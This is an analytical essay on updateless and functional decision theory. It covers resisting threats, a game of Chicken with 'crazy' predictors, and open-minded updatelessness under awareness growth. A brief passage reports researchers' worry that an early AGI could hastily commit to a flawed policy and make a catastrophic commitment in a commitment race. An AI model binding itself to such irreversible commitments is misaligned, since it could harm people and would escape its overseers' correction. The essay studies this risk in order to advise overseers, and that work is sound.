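An opponent can also try to change what an agent does by threatening her, without drawing her attention to anything new. The extortionist left alone the shopkeeper who would have refused to pay. Defenders of updateless decision theory argue from cases like this that an agent who chooses her policy in advance can resist threats. The argument works well for opponents who respond to her policy, so she also has to consider how many don't.

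### The argument for refusing

The defence has four premises:

1. The threatener can predict the target's policy.
2. He makes a threat only if he expects to gain from it.
3. He gains only if the target gives in.
4. The target's policy is to refuse.

If all four premises are true, the threatener makes no threat, and the target never suffers the harm that refusing would bring. She controls only the last premise and can be wrong about the other three, which describe the threatener.

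In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an AI system that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring her $100 million. She is very risk-averse, so she deploys it only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

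Suppose the agent waits until the demand arrives and then compares the consequences of its two actions. The virus is already in place, so paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million. The agent pays, and the researcher, who foresaw this, deploys the virus. An agent reasons this way if it follows causal decision theory, the standard theory among philosophers, which evaluates an action by what it would cause. If the agent compares whole policies instead, it finds that the researcher never deploys the virus against an agent that would refuse, so a policy of refusing costs nothing. Soares and Fallenstein call this approach policy selection and credit it to Wei Dai.

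In the second example, a researcher profits without threatening anything. An agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million if she sent it a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent wouldn't. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

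Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. An agent who follows this theory pays. Once it has the message, paying would mean that there is no scandal, so it would lose only $100 million rather than $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. By the prior, the policy of paying loses

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

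on average, while the policy of refusing loses only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. An agent following causal decision theory also refuses here, although it gave in to the virus. An agent that compares policies by its prior refuses in both cases.

### How a policy can affect an earlier prediction

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai treats a choice as having logical consequences as well as physical ones, so the agent's choice can make a difference to the researcher's prediction even though she makes it before the agent acts. Suppose the agent runs a program S. If S returns "refuse" when it receives a demand, then so does every logically equivalent program, wherever and whenever it runs. A perfect predictor in effect runs such a program, so when the agent determines what S returns, it also determines the prediction. If the predictor is less accurate, the agent has to estimate how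 closely the prediction follows its choice.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a closely related theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a predictor of its choices to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. A small chance of malfunction weakens this connection but doesn't eliminate it. Yudkowsky and Soares list resistance to blackmail among the theory's advantages and claim that an agent who follows it doesn't need to bind itself in advance.

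Critics object that a predictor can reward any silly way of deciding, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that rewarding agents for how they reach their decisions would be unfair. But the predictor in their main example, Newcomb's problem (a version of the two-box case with one opaque box), responds only to what it expects an agent to do. Any agent can get the large prize by predictably taking one box. The same reply works for extortion if the extortionist leaves alone everyone who would refuse, whatever their reasons.

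### Chicken against a normal predictor

Macé and colleagues study the defence in a version of Chicken where one player, the predictor, moves first and either dares (drives straight on) or swerves. Alice sees this move before making her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. If the predictor swerves, she does best to dare, so her only difficult choice is what to do if the predictor dares.

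A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy and plays the best reply to it. If Alice is updateful, she swerves when she sees the predictor dare, because swerving gets her −1 and daring gets her −10. The predictor foresees this, so it dares, and she gets −1.

An updateless Alice compares policies. If her policy is always to dare, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, it dares and she gets −1. She therefore chooses always to dare. The predictor still moves first, but it has already worked out her policy and responds to it. Since a normal predictor doesn't dare against this policy, Alice never has to dare after the predictor has dared.

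### Predictors that dare whatever Alice does

A crazy predictor dares whatever Alice's policy is. Suppose she is fully aware that she might meet one, and assigns this a prior probability of p(C). She can't tell the two types apart before the predictor moves.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10 × p(C) |
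| Swerve when the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The two policies are equally good if p(C) is 0.1. If it is 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5 and Alice should dare. If it is 0.3, always daring is worth −3, so she should swerve when the predictor dares.

In the second case, a normal predictor exploits her caution by daring because it foresees that she'll swerve. It would have swerved if it had foreseen that she would dare. Alice is updateless and knows about every type of opponent, but she still gives in to one she could have deterred. The defence therefore depends on her prior as well as on her being updateless, since an updateful Alice would swerve whatever her prior was.

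The threshold also depends on the stakes. In the virus example, suppose that some researchers would deploy the virus against any agent, and the rest only against an agent that would pay. An agent that always pays loses $100 million to either kind. If the damage is exactly $150 million, an agent that always refuses loses $150 million to the first kind and nothing to the second, so refusing is better as long as fewer than two thirds of the researchers are of the first kind. In Chicken, a crash is ten times as bad as swerving, so the threshold is one tenth. By this reasoning, threats are hardest to resist when the demand is small and the threatened damage is enormous.

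### Refusing a threat that has already been made

Schwarz's main example in *On Functional Decision Theory* is of this kind. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He predicts people's reactions extremely well, though not infallibly, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid that, even if people who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed.

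Alice can end up in the same position. Suppose p(C) is 0.05, her policy is always to dare, and she sees the predictor dare. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she knows this one is crazy. Her policy now requires her to crash, though daring can't deter this opponent. The defender replies that she chose the policy knowing this might happen, and that its expected value under her prior was still −0.5 rather than −1.

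In the $1 case, an updateless agent might well agree with Schwarz. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. A person who would refuse to pay is ruined whenever the blackmailer mistakenly expects payment, so judged by the prior, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes this mistake less than about once in a million times. Even an extremely reliable blackmailer could make it more often than that. But this doesn't refute Schwarz, who can stipulate a more reliable blackmailer.

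Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes Paul Christiano, who suspects that much of the dispute is semantic, about what words like "right" mean and which questions are interesting. This seems plausible for threats. *On Functional Decision Theory* accepts that blackmailers are less likely to approach people known to follow functional decision theory. The two sides disagree about whether this makes it rational to refuse once a blackmailer has turned up.

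Schwarz also points out that an agent can deter blackmailers without a new decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying will refuse, even if he considers only what his action would cause. In Chicken, Alice would have to dislike backing down by more than 9 units to find swerving worse than a crash. Normal predictors would then swerve. But she would dare against everyone, however common crazy predictors were, whereas an updateless Alice would dare only if p(C) was below 1/10. Pride is therefore a cruder defence, unless whoever instils it has first worked out that crazy predictors are rare enough for daring to be worthwhile.

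His last worry is that someone might set out to punish followers of functional decision theory. An engineer who expected to meet such a person would be wise not to build an agent that follows the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares could call the punishment unfair, since it depends on how the agent decides and not on what it does. That may be a good reason not to judge the theory by this case, but the agent would still be punished.

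### Threateners who commit first

A threatener who responds to Alice's policy is vulnerable to it, so he may try to commit before he knows it. In the comments under *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader, Dagon, argues that a "crazy" opponent is interchangeable with a normal one who managed to commit first. Macé and colleagues reply that crazy types needn't be irrational. They may have unusual preferences that make daring their best move whatever Alice does, or, in more realistic bargaining, they may have rationally committed to some principle of fairness.

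Both points make Alice's position harder. When she estimates p(C), she has to count everyone who has stopped responding to her policy, including sensible opponents who acted early. If many opponents have had the chance to act early, p(C) could easily exceed 1/10.

The threatener may also be updateless. Suppose an opponent has the same payoffs as Alice, can't predict her, and must either bind itself to dare or swerve. It has credence 0.05 that she never swerves. Binding itself has an expected payoff of 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, which is better than the −1 it expects from swerving. Alice has the same credence that her opponent will dare whatever she does, so she decides always to dare. Each has followed the best policy by its own prior, and both get −10.

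Soto (2024) warns in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that if all agents are confident enough that others will yield, they will all commit to being aggressive and end up in conflict.

A commenter on the post replies that updateless agents shouldn't find themselves in commitment races. An updateless agent needn't swerve just because it learns that its counterpart is going straight. It can go straight often enough to make the counterpart regret not cooperating.

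The Chicken example shows how much this could help. Suppose the normal predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's, and she dares with probability r when it dares. The predictor expects −10r from daring and −1 from swerving, so it swerves if r is even slightly above 1/10. Against a crazy predictor, Alice then gets about

0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9.

The whole policy is worth about −1.9 × p(C). If p(C) is below about 0.53, this is better than always swerving when the predictor dares. By randomizing, Alice can resist normal predictors even if crazy ones are five times as common as the original threshold allowed.

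This works only if the predictor foresees the odds but not the result of her randomizing. If it foresaw the result, it would dare exactly when she was going to swerve. Another commenter under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that an agent could use quantum randomness, which even an opponent with far more computing power can't predict. The commenter adds that updateless commitments help only against opponents who can predict an agent better than chance. An agent who wants to deter threats should therefore make her policy easy to predict, even if she hides the result of a particular randomization.

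Soto doubts that a willingness to crash is enough to resist threats. If Alice holds out for what she considers a fair outcome, her opponent may adopt a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from its own, instead of accepting hers. Whether holding out is worthwhile depends, again, on her prior about such opponents.

Another reply is that neither side can commit first, because an agent's program already determines its decision and calculating only reveals what that decision is. Soto answers that the agents don't know the result in advance. One of them may stop calculating early because it thinks its opponent will simulate it and play the best reply, which makes being aggressive look like a good idea. That agent has then committed first in the relevant sense, but has thought less about its strategy.

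### What an agent gives up by not updating

Soto's broader objection is that an agent has to trade the benefits of learning against its strength in bargaining. His example is a version of counterfactual mugging in which the outcome depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, rather than on a coin flip. The agent doesn't yet know the digit. Given its present credences, it would like to be an agent that pays if the digit turns out to be unfavourable. If it calculates the digit and lets the answer guide its choice, it loses this advantage. But knowing the digit might be useful elsewhere, and general theorems show that information helps an agent pursue its goals in many circumstances.

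The same problem arises in Chicken. If Alice lets her action depend on the predictor's move, she can avoid a crash, but the predictor can then use its move to control her. Soto argues that this can happen even if she doesn't see the move. If she thinks hard about what her opponent will probably do and adapts to her conclusion, an opponent who foresees this can exploit her.

An agent could learn everything first and then decide which information to use. Her opponent can influence that decision if it depends on what she has learned. If it doesn't, she is being updateless about the information.

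In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this description of updatelessness. He thinks an updateless agent never has to remain ignorant. It learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, which protects it from being harmed by what it learns. Dai's agent with the urn, for example, predicts colours from the balls that remain.

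Soto accepts this and admits that his picture of agents "scared" of information was something of a caricature. But he thinks the trade-off remains, because an updateless agent has to decide in advance which of its future actions will depend on which information, and no rule for making that decision is right for every set of beliefs. If its prior favours responding flexibly to everything it observes, the agent can choose to do that, but it can't change its mind later about which kind of flexibility was best.

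A commenter proposes that, as a compromise, an agent update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still do well against ordinary predictors. It would do badly in the version of the mugging that uses the digit of pi, but the commenter accepts that. Soto objects that philosophers since Quine have doubted there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information. His more serious objection is that other agents may not adopt the same rule, and may gain by committing before they calculate. The commenter asked for a realistic example of bargaining where it helps not to update on calculations, and Soto left the question for a later conversation. Without such an example, it is hard to tell how much an agent would lose by adopting the compromise.

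Soto and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether highly intelligent agents would overcome these problems. According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects them to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto compares this to beating a copy of yourself at Go, which doesn't get easier as you improve, because your opponent improves too. More capable agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also better ways to cheat. He grants that practical solutions might one day almost eliminate the problem, though he isn't sure he is that optimistic.

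He also questions whether agents that follow the policy with the best average result would survive for long. With p(C) at 0.05, always daring has the higher expected utility, but one encounter in twenty ends in a crash. If a single crash would permanently disable Alice, she might prefer to lose 1 every time. But an agent that always gives way may gradually lose most of its resources to those who exploit it. Soto doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

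Soto's remaining worry is that any prior will leave a lot out because the world is so complicated. A defender of updatelessness can answer that the agent should allow for this in its prior. Soto considers this answer in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* and replies that the prior has to end somewhere, long before the agent has enough information to commit itself forever with confidence. Alice could work out when to dare because she had already thought of crazy predictors.

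## What an updateless agent can do when its awareness grows

Suppose instead that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She can conceive only of normal ones, so she commits to always daring and expects never to see a predictor dare. Then she sees one dare. It occurs to her that some predictors might dare whatever she does, and that she might have chosen a different policy if she had thought of this earlier. She now has to decide whether to keep the commitment.

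Macé and colleagues studied this problem because of AGI, meaning AI with abilities as general as a person's. They worry that the pressure to commit first will lead an early AGI to hastily adopt a version of updatelessness that mishandles awareness growth, and then to make a catastrophic commitment. They want their research to eventually produce advice for the people overseeing such systems. But the problem arises for any agent that commits before it has thought of everything relevant.

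Time 0 is the moment when an agent decides to become updateless. If her awareness grows later, she can judge policies by the prior she had at time 0 or by the one she now thinks she should have had then.

### Keeping the old plan

An agent is closed-mindedly updateless if she sticks to her current plan when her awareness grows. For example, a closed-minded Alice sees the predictor dare, thinks of crazy predictors, and still dares, as she had planned.

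Such an agent never departs from an earlier plan, and nobody can influence her by bringing up new possibilities. But she can do badly even when she has no opponent. Suppose the conservationist committed to releasing the moth before she thought of the danger to the native plants. If she now decides that she should have given that danger a credence of 0.2 from the start, releasing the moth is worth −2 by her revised prior, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. A closed-minded conservationist still releases it. Her commitment has no deterrent effect here, because the moth's behavior doesn't depend on her policy.

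The closed-minded rule also sometimes doesn't specify what the agent should do. As Macé and colleagues point out, she may become aware of a constraint that makes an action in her plan impossible. A chess beginner might resolve to castle as soon as her king is attacked, and then learn that a player can't castle while in check. The agent could be open-minded in such cases, or follow whichever possible policy is closest to the old one. For this reason, Macé and colleagues don't think the gap is very serious. But the second option requires a measure of closeness, and it isn't obvious whether moving the king or the rook is closer to castling.

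### Choosing again by a better prior

An agent has open-minded priors if, whenever her awareness grows, she replaces her prior with the one she now thinks she should have had at time 0, covering everything she can now conceive of. This differs from conditionalization because Alice works out how likely she should have considered crazy predictors before the predictor moved, rather than how likely this predictor is to be crazy given that it has just dared.

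Macé and colleagues leave open what determines the prior an agent should have had. They favour giving the agent a set of principles that yields a prior for any awareness state, so that she can reapply them whenever her awareness grows. For example, if Alice accepts the principle of indifference, which divides credence equally between the hypotheses, she assigns credence 1/2 each to normal and crazy predictors. They call this example unrealistic. A somewhat more realistic Alice would consider which evolutionary processes might have shaped her opponents' reasoning and how often each produces opponents who dare regardless.

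What Alice does can depend on which principle she uses. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.2 to a process that makes 30 per cent of predictors crazy and 0.8 to one that makes 2 per cent crazy. Her prior for a crazy predictor is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076. This is below the threshold of 0.1 at which a fully aware Alice would start to swerve, whereas the principle of indifference gives her a prior well above it. Reverse Bayesianism can't determine her prior, because she had considered only one type of predictor before and so has no ratio to preserve.

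Her principles may also change as she reflects on them. One of the three people who proposed open-minded updatelessness says in a comment under *In defense of open minded UDT* that the original idea included revising a prior through such philosophical reflection as well as through awareness growth.

Ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU) combines open-minded priors with a rule for choosing a policy. "Ex ante" means "judged from the outset". Whenever her awareness grows, an EA-OMU agent adopts the prior she should have had, then follows the available policy that is best by that prior. A policy is available if it prescribes everything she has done so far. If the conservationist has already released half of her moths when she thinks of the native plants, she can't switch to a policy of never releasing any, but she can choose one that prescribes releasing half and then stopping.

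### Meacham's precedent

Philosophers had already considered acting on a plan that one never made. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a puzzle from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, ever faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she'll be expelled from Eden, which has a utility of −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her. So she takes them all and ends up with −9.

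Eve would have done well if she could have bound herself beforehand to stop after a hundred pieces. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that standard decision theory is not at fault, since it leads to disaster only when people can't bind themselves. Meacham objects that this amounts to saying that Eve would be fine in a different situation. A theory should also give her good advice in the situation she is in.

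He shows that such advice is possible by constructing what he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to perform the act she would have bound herself to if she'd had the chance. A comprehensive strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem, and its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gives to w. This is very similar to McAllister's formula for UDT. The theory permits Eve to stop at some point and keep most of the apple.

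She needs no special willpower, and she doesn't need to have made a plan before Satan arrives. When she has to act, she works out which strategy she would have wanted and follows it. This makes cohesive decision theory a useful model for an agent whose awareness grows, because such an agent can't have planned for possibilities she hadn't thought of.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences when she has better-informed ones. He answers that the strategy can tell her to respond to what she has learned, so the theory doesn't ignore her evidence. He also thinks that saying she should maximize expected utility by her current credences assumes the theory under dispute. He admits that cohesive decision theory has counterintuitive results. For instance, it tells an alcoholic to go to a bar she enjoys, even though she expects to start drinking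 there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

The theory also requires an account of "initial credences". Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first credences the agent happened to have. A more attractive option, he thinks, is to use her ur-priors, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Another is to use the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

The choice matters when the agent learns of a new theory. In *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Meacham imagines someone who has credence 0.4 in theory T and 0.6 in theory U, and who then hears of a plausible third theory, V. He considers a rule that sets her credences at any time to her ur-priors conditional on her current evidence. If her ur-priors are the credences she started with, this rule, like ordinary conditionalization, generally can't give V any credence.

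The agent can give V some credence if her ur-priors represent her evidential standards, which are roughly what she finds plausible apart from any evidence. Those standards can change over time. One could say that her standards always supported giving V some credence, and that she made a mistake by leaving it out. Or one could say that hearing of V changed her standards, in which case she needn't have been irrational before or after. Meacham acknowledges that his account has no rules for how evidential standards should change, but he isn't convinced that there must be any.

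Cohesive decision theory yields different kinds of updatelessness depending on which account of ur-priors it is combined with. If Alice uses the credences she actually started with, she gives crazy predictors no weight and always dares, as a closed-minded agent would. If she uses evidential standards that changed when she thought of crazy predictors, she behaves much like an EA-OMU agent.

### Chicken with a type of predictor Alice hasn't thought of

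Macé and colleagues model Alice's discovery with two game trees, a small one with only the normal predictor and a large one that also includes the crazy predictor. They assume that the predictor is aware of both types from the start, and that Alice becomes aware of the crazy type if and only if she sees the predictor dare.

When Alice was fully aware, there were two histories, each recording only what she had seen. Now there are three, because a history also has to include her awareness state. She might want to respond differently to the same move once she can conceive of another explanation for it.

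| History | What the predictor did | Types of predictor Alice can conceive of |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | Swerved | Normal |
| h2 | Dared | Normal |
| h3 | Dared | Normal and crazy |

A policy therefore has three letters, one for each history in order, with d for daring and s for swerving. Under ddd, Alice always dares. Under dds, she dares at h1 and h2 but swerves at h3. In fact, h2 never occurs, because seeing the predictor dare always makes her aware of the crazy type. But it is part of the game she thinks she is playing at the start, so she needs to plan for it.

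At time 0, she can choose only the first two letters, because the third concerns a history she has no conception of. She chooses dd, because a normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she would dare at h2. The normal predictor can still foresee what she would do in the history she has no conception of.

If a predictor that isn't crazy foresees ddd, it swerves, so Alice dares, gets 0 and never learns about crazy predictors. If it foresees dds, it dares, knowing that this will make Alice aware of the crazy type and that she will then swerve. A crazy predictor dares in either case. Let p be the prior probability that Alice, at h3, thinks she should have assigned to the predictor being crazy.

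| Policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility by the revised prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ddd | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| dds | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Compared with ddd, the policy dds gives Alice 1 less if the predictor is normal and 9 more if it is crazy. So dds is better when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 1/10, which is the same threshold as when she was fully aware. If p is 0.3, ddd has an expected value of −3, so EA-OMU selects dds and she swerves.

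If p is 0.05, ddd is worth −0.5 and EA-OMU selects it instead. Alice then dares at h3 even though she can be sure of a crash, as she would have if she had been fully aware from the start. An EA-OMU agent takes account of the hypotheses she has discovered, but she still judges her policy from the standpoint of the outset and doesn't change the weights in response to what has happened.

The example assumes that Alice thinks of crazy predictors when she sees the predictor dare. Macé and colleagues note that she might think of something else, such as that the predictor swerved and her senses deceived her. If that were the only new explanation she thought of, she would have no reason to swerve, because daring is the best response to a predictor that has swerved. Her decision would then depend on which explanation occurred to her, even with the same opponent and the same observations.

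### When an opponent exploits awareness growth

Now suppose that p is above 1/10 and Alice follows EA-OMU. A normal predictor foresees dds and dares. Its daring makes her aware of the crazy type, which leads her to swerve. If it had swerved, she would have remained unaware of the crazy type and dared. A normal predictor can therefore benefit from the existence of crazy ones.

Macé and colleagues define awareness-growth exploitability as a property of an agent's way of choosing policies. An agent is exploitable if there is some decision problem with adversaries in which, for some priors and some type of adversary, both of these conditions hold:

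1. That type's best policy increases the agent's awareness.
2. Given that the agent is facing that type, the policy that is now best for her yields strictly less expected utility than the policy that was best before her awareness grew. She evaluates both policies in her new awareness state.

The normal predictor meets the first condition because its best reply to dds is to dare, which makes Alice aware of the crazy type. It meets the second because, if the predictor is normal, Alice's new policy, dds, gives her −1, while her old one, ddd, would have given her 0. An EA-OMU agent is therefore exploitable.

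The crazy predictor also makes Alice aware of something by daring, but it doesn't exploit her in this sense. Against this predictor, her new policy gives her −1 and her old one would have given her −10, so becoming aware leaves her 9 better off. When the opponent that does exploit her makes the same move and she changes her policy in the same way, she ends up 1 worse off.

The definition also excludes the fully aware Alice who gave crazy predictors a prior of 0.3. She too lost 1 when a normal predictor took advantage of her caution, but her awareness didn't grow. It is disputed whether losing the same amount after a discovery is any worse.

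### Why Alice can't always have both

At h3, Alice can choose between the policies dds and ddd. If p is above 1/10, dds is optimal ex ante but exploitable, while ddd is unexploitable but not optimal ex ante. So no rule for choosing between them can guarantee both ex ante optimality and unexploitability.

Macé and colleagues describe when this happens. An adversary can benefit by making the agent aware of something that changes her mind about which policy is best. The new policy harms her in the worlds where that adversary makes her aware of it, but it is optimal over all the possible worlds together. In Chicken, Alice loses 1 in the worlds with a normal predictor and gains 9 in the worlds with a crazy one. She has to follow the same policy in both because she can't tell them apart when she sees the predictor dare.

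The paper considers only policies that don't randomize. The conflict is narrower if Alice can randomize. Under the same assumptions as in the fully aware game, she can deter normal predictors by daring at h3 with a probability just above 1/10, and they then never make her aware of anything. With p at 0.3, this policy is worth about −0.57, which is better than the −1 from dds or the −3 from ddd, and no normal predictor exploits it. But once p is above about 0.53, she does best to swerve at h3, and normal predictors can exploit her again. Randomizing would therefore let her have both properties in more cases, but not in all.

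### Refusing to revise when an opponent would gain

A closed-minded Alice is unexploitable because she acts as if she had never thought of crazy predictors. But she also ignores every other discovery, including those that no opponent could use against her. Unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU) is meant to avoid this drawback. When a UE-OMU agent makes a discovery, she works out what she would do under EA-OMU. She revises her policy accordingly unless the revision would make her exploitable, in which case she accepts only policies that were acceptable to her before her awareness grew.

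The next table shows what each kind of agent does at the moment of discovery if it can't randomize. The conservationist has just thought of the danger to the native plants and gives it a probability of 0.2. Alice has just seen the predictor dare.

| Agent | Conservationist | Alice, p = 0.05 | Alice, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Keeps the moth caged | Swerves | Swerves |
| Closed-minded | Releases it | Dares | Dares |
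| EA-OMU | Keeps it caged | Dares | Swerves |
| UE-OMU | Keeps it caged | Dares | Dares |

EA-OMU and UE-OMU differ only in the last column. A UE-OMU Alice follows ddd even though she knows that, by the prior she now endorses, ddd is worth −3 and dds is worth −1. Macé and colleagues stress that this problem can arise in practice, because she will become aware of crazy predictors if she meets one. A UE-OMU Alice reaches h3 only by meeting a crazy predictor, since normal predictors swerve when they foresee ddd. She therefore crashes every time she refuses to be exploited at h3.

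UE-OMU probably also inherits a problem from the closed-minded rule. If the agent discovers that her old plan is impossible and any revision would make her exploitable, she may have no acceptable policy left.

### Which kind of open-mindedness is better

Macé and colleagues prefer EA-OMU because they see ex-ante optimality as one of the motivations for being updateless, and they think UE-OMU gives too much priority to avoiding exploitation. An agent who endorses her new prior, and finds it unacceptable to follow a policy that is suboptimal by it, has to accept that opponents will sometimes exploit her.

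Their complaint is easier to see if Alice thinks she should have given crazy predictors a prior of 0.99. The second condition in the definition of exploitability compares her policies given that the predictor is normal, so it makes no difference that normal predictors are very rare. Swerving would still lose her 1 against a normal predictor, so UE-OMU still requires her to dare. But daring makes her crash into the crazy predictors, so by that prior it is worth −9.9, while swerving is worth −1.

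The best argument for UE-OMU is probably that Alice shouldn't put much trust in her revised prior. She has to estimate p on the spot, after an opponent has drawn her attention to the hypothesis, and nothing in the theory of awareness growth determines its value. If she settles on 0.2 when a more careful estimate would have been 0.02, EA-OMU leads her to swerve, which is worth −1, even though always daring is worth −0.2 by the careful estimate. An opponent can take advantage of this if he knows that she tends to overestimate dangers she has just heard of. If she follows UE-OMU, she doesn't need a good estimate of p, because she dares whatever its value is.

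An EA-OMU agent can allow for some of this. If Alice knows that she exaggerates new dangers, she should lower p, and if p falls below 1/10, she should dare under EA-OMU as well. The two rules therefore differ only when, after every correction she can make, she still thinks that more than one predictor in ten is crazy. UE-OMU is more appealing for an agent who can't correct her estimates, or for a designer who has to choose the agent's rule in advance and expects the agent's estimates to be badly inflated.

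Even a designer would have to consider how much expected utility each mistake could lose. Alice loses at most 1 if she swerves when she should have dared, but as much as 9 if she dares when she should have swerved. With these payoffs, it seems better to risk being exploited. The reverse can be true when the threatened harm is only slightly worse than giving in. If Alice lost 9 by swerving and 10 by crashing, swerving would lose her 9 against a normal predictor and save her only 1 against a crazy one. Under EA-OMU, she would then swerve only if p were above 9/10, and she could lose nearly 9 by overestimating p.

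People might also seek Alice out to exploit her. In the example, chance determines which predictor she meets, and her policy doesn't affect the odds. An extortionist can choose his targets and may prefer an agent who is known to revise her plans. EA-OMU can account for this in principle, since it evaluates a policy by the probability of each outcome given that she follows it. But Alice would have to know how her reputation affects who approaches her, and the extortionists may have tactics she hasn't yet thought of.

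### When an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded

An agent who follows EA-OMU might later stop because she decides she would be better off committing to a known policy and ignoring whatever she thinks of afterwards, at least as long as the policy still tells her what to do. Macé and colleagues think she would want to do this only if at least one of three conditions held.

An agent might find that remaining open-minded takes too much calculation. An EA-OMU agent has to construct a new prior and compare all of her available policies each time she becomes aware of something new, whereas a closed-minded agent does this once. If further discoveries are unlikely to change the best policy by much, the extra calculation may not be worthwhile.

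Closing her mind might also benefit her by changing how others respond. Macé and colleagues suggest that opponents could find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. This could matter in Chicken, because their crazy type includes predictors that dare only because they wrongly expect Alice to swerve. Suppose that 4 per cent of predictors dare whatever she does, and another 8 per cent would misjudge an open-minded Alice but not a closed-minded one. If she stays open-minded, p is 0.12, so she swerves when the predictor dares and expects a payoff of −1. If she visibly commits to always daring, the 8 per cent read her correctly and swerve, and she expects −0.4. So if Alice already knows about crazy predictors, her own prior gives her a good reason to close her mind before the game begins.

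Finally, she might expect open-mindedness to leave her with beliefs or preferences that she doesn't currently endorse. Someone who expects to meet a skilled manipulator may not want to defer to whatever she'll think afterwards, even if she'll be aware of more by then. This condition is harder to apply than the others, because a person who becomes more aware often has good reasons to adopt beliefs she would previously have rejected. To tell these cases apart, she would need beliefs about how she'll think once she has conceived of things she can't conceive of now. Macé and colleagues say they would need to extend their framework to model this.

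## Whether being made aware defeats the defence against threats

An open-minded agent revises her prior whenever she thinks of something new, so an opponent might be able to threaten her just by doing something she had never imagined. Kokotajlo raised this objection in the comments on open-minded updatelessness. Jesse Clifton, one of the three people who proposed the theory, replied that an agent who gives in to such a threat is no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the start.

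### Kokotajlo's objection and Clifton's reply

Suppose every agent works out the prior it now thinks it should have started with, and follows the policy that would have been best to commit to under this reconstructed prior. Kokotajlo points out that these priors change as agents learn of strategies they hadn't expected, and that agents can cause such changes in each other. If one agent acts "crazy" in a way that nobody foresaw, the others may add that possibility to their priors and give it a lot of weight.

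Some agents will notice that they can commit to a crazy strategy that leaves others worse off if they resist, then wait for the others to find out. The others then conclude from their revised priors that the best commitment would have been to give way, so they give way. Every agent now has a reason to commit before the rest, as Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races problem*. He imagines a threatener gloating over a victim who follows EA-OMU. The threatener expects her to give in because his threat will make her aware of something, even though she won't update on it.

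Clifton answered that Macé and colleagues had already described this kind of exploitation, and that he didn't see what was wrong with it. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and thought them common enough, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited that plan too.

Kokotajlo asked how this was any better than ordinary exploitability. Someone learns that you give in to threats, so he threatens you, and you give in and wish you had never been born. Yet even if you had foreseen the threat, giving in would have seemed the better plan.

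But Clifton had meant only that the agent knows a certain kind of threatener exists, which is different from knowing that a threat is coming. An agent who is sure that the predictor will dare can no longer deter it, so she might as well swerve. An agent who knows only that some predictors are crazy still has others to deter, and she considers them when she chooses her policy. Clifton then asked what Kokotajlo objected to. If Kokotajlo thought that even a fully aware agent should never swerve, he would have to think so however common she believed crazy predictors to be. If he objected only to swerving after a discovery, he would have to explain why the same choice, based on the same prior, is worse because Alice arrived at that prior late.

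Clifton seems right about this, since it would be odd to insist on always daring if nearly every predictor were crazy. Kokotajlo's worry about a race to commit is separate, though, because agents could be no worse off than under full awareness and still rush to commit. He acknowledged that he might be missing something about the proposal, and he found it plausible that EA-OMU at least improves on naive consequentialism.

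Clifton also wrote that revising a prior after awareness growth differs from updating on evidence because it only encourages other agents to tell you things "you would've wanted to be aware of ex ante".

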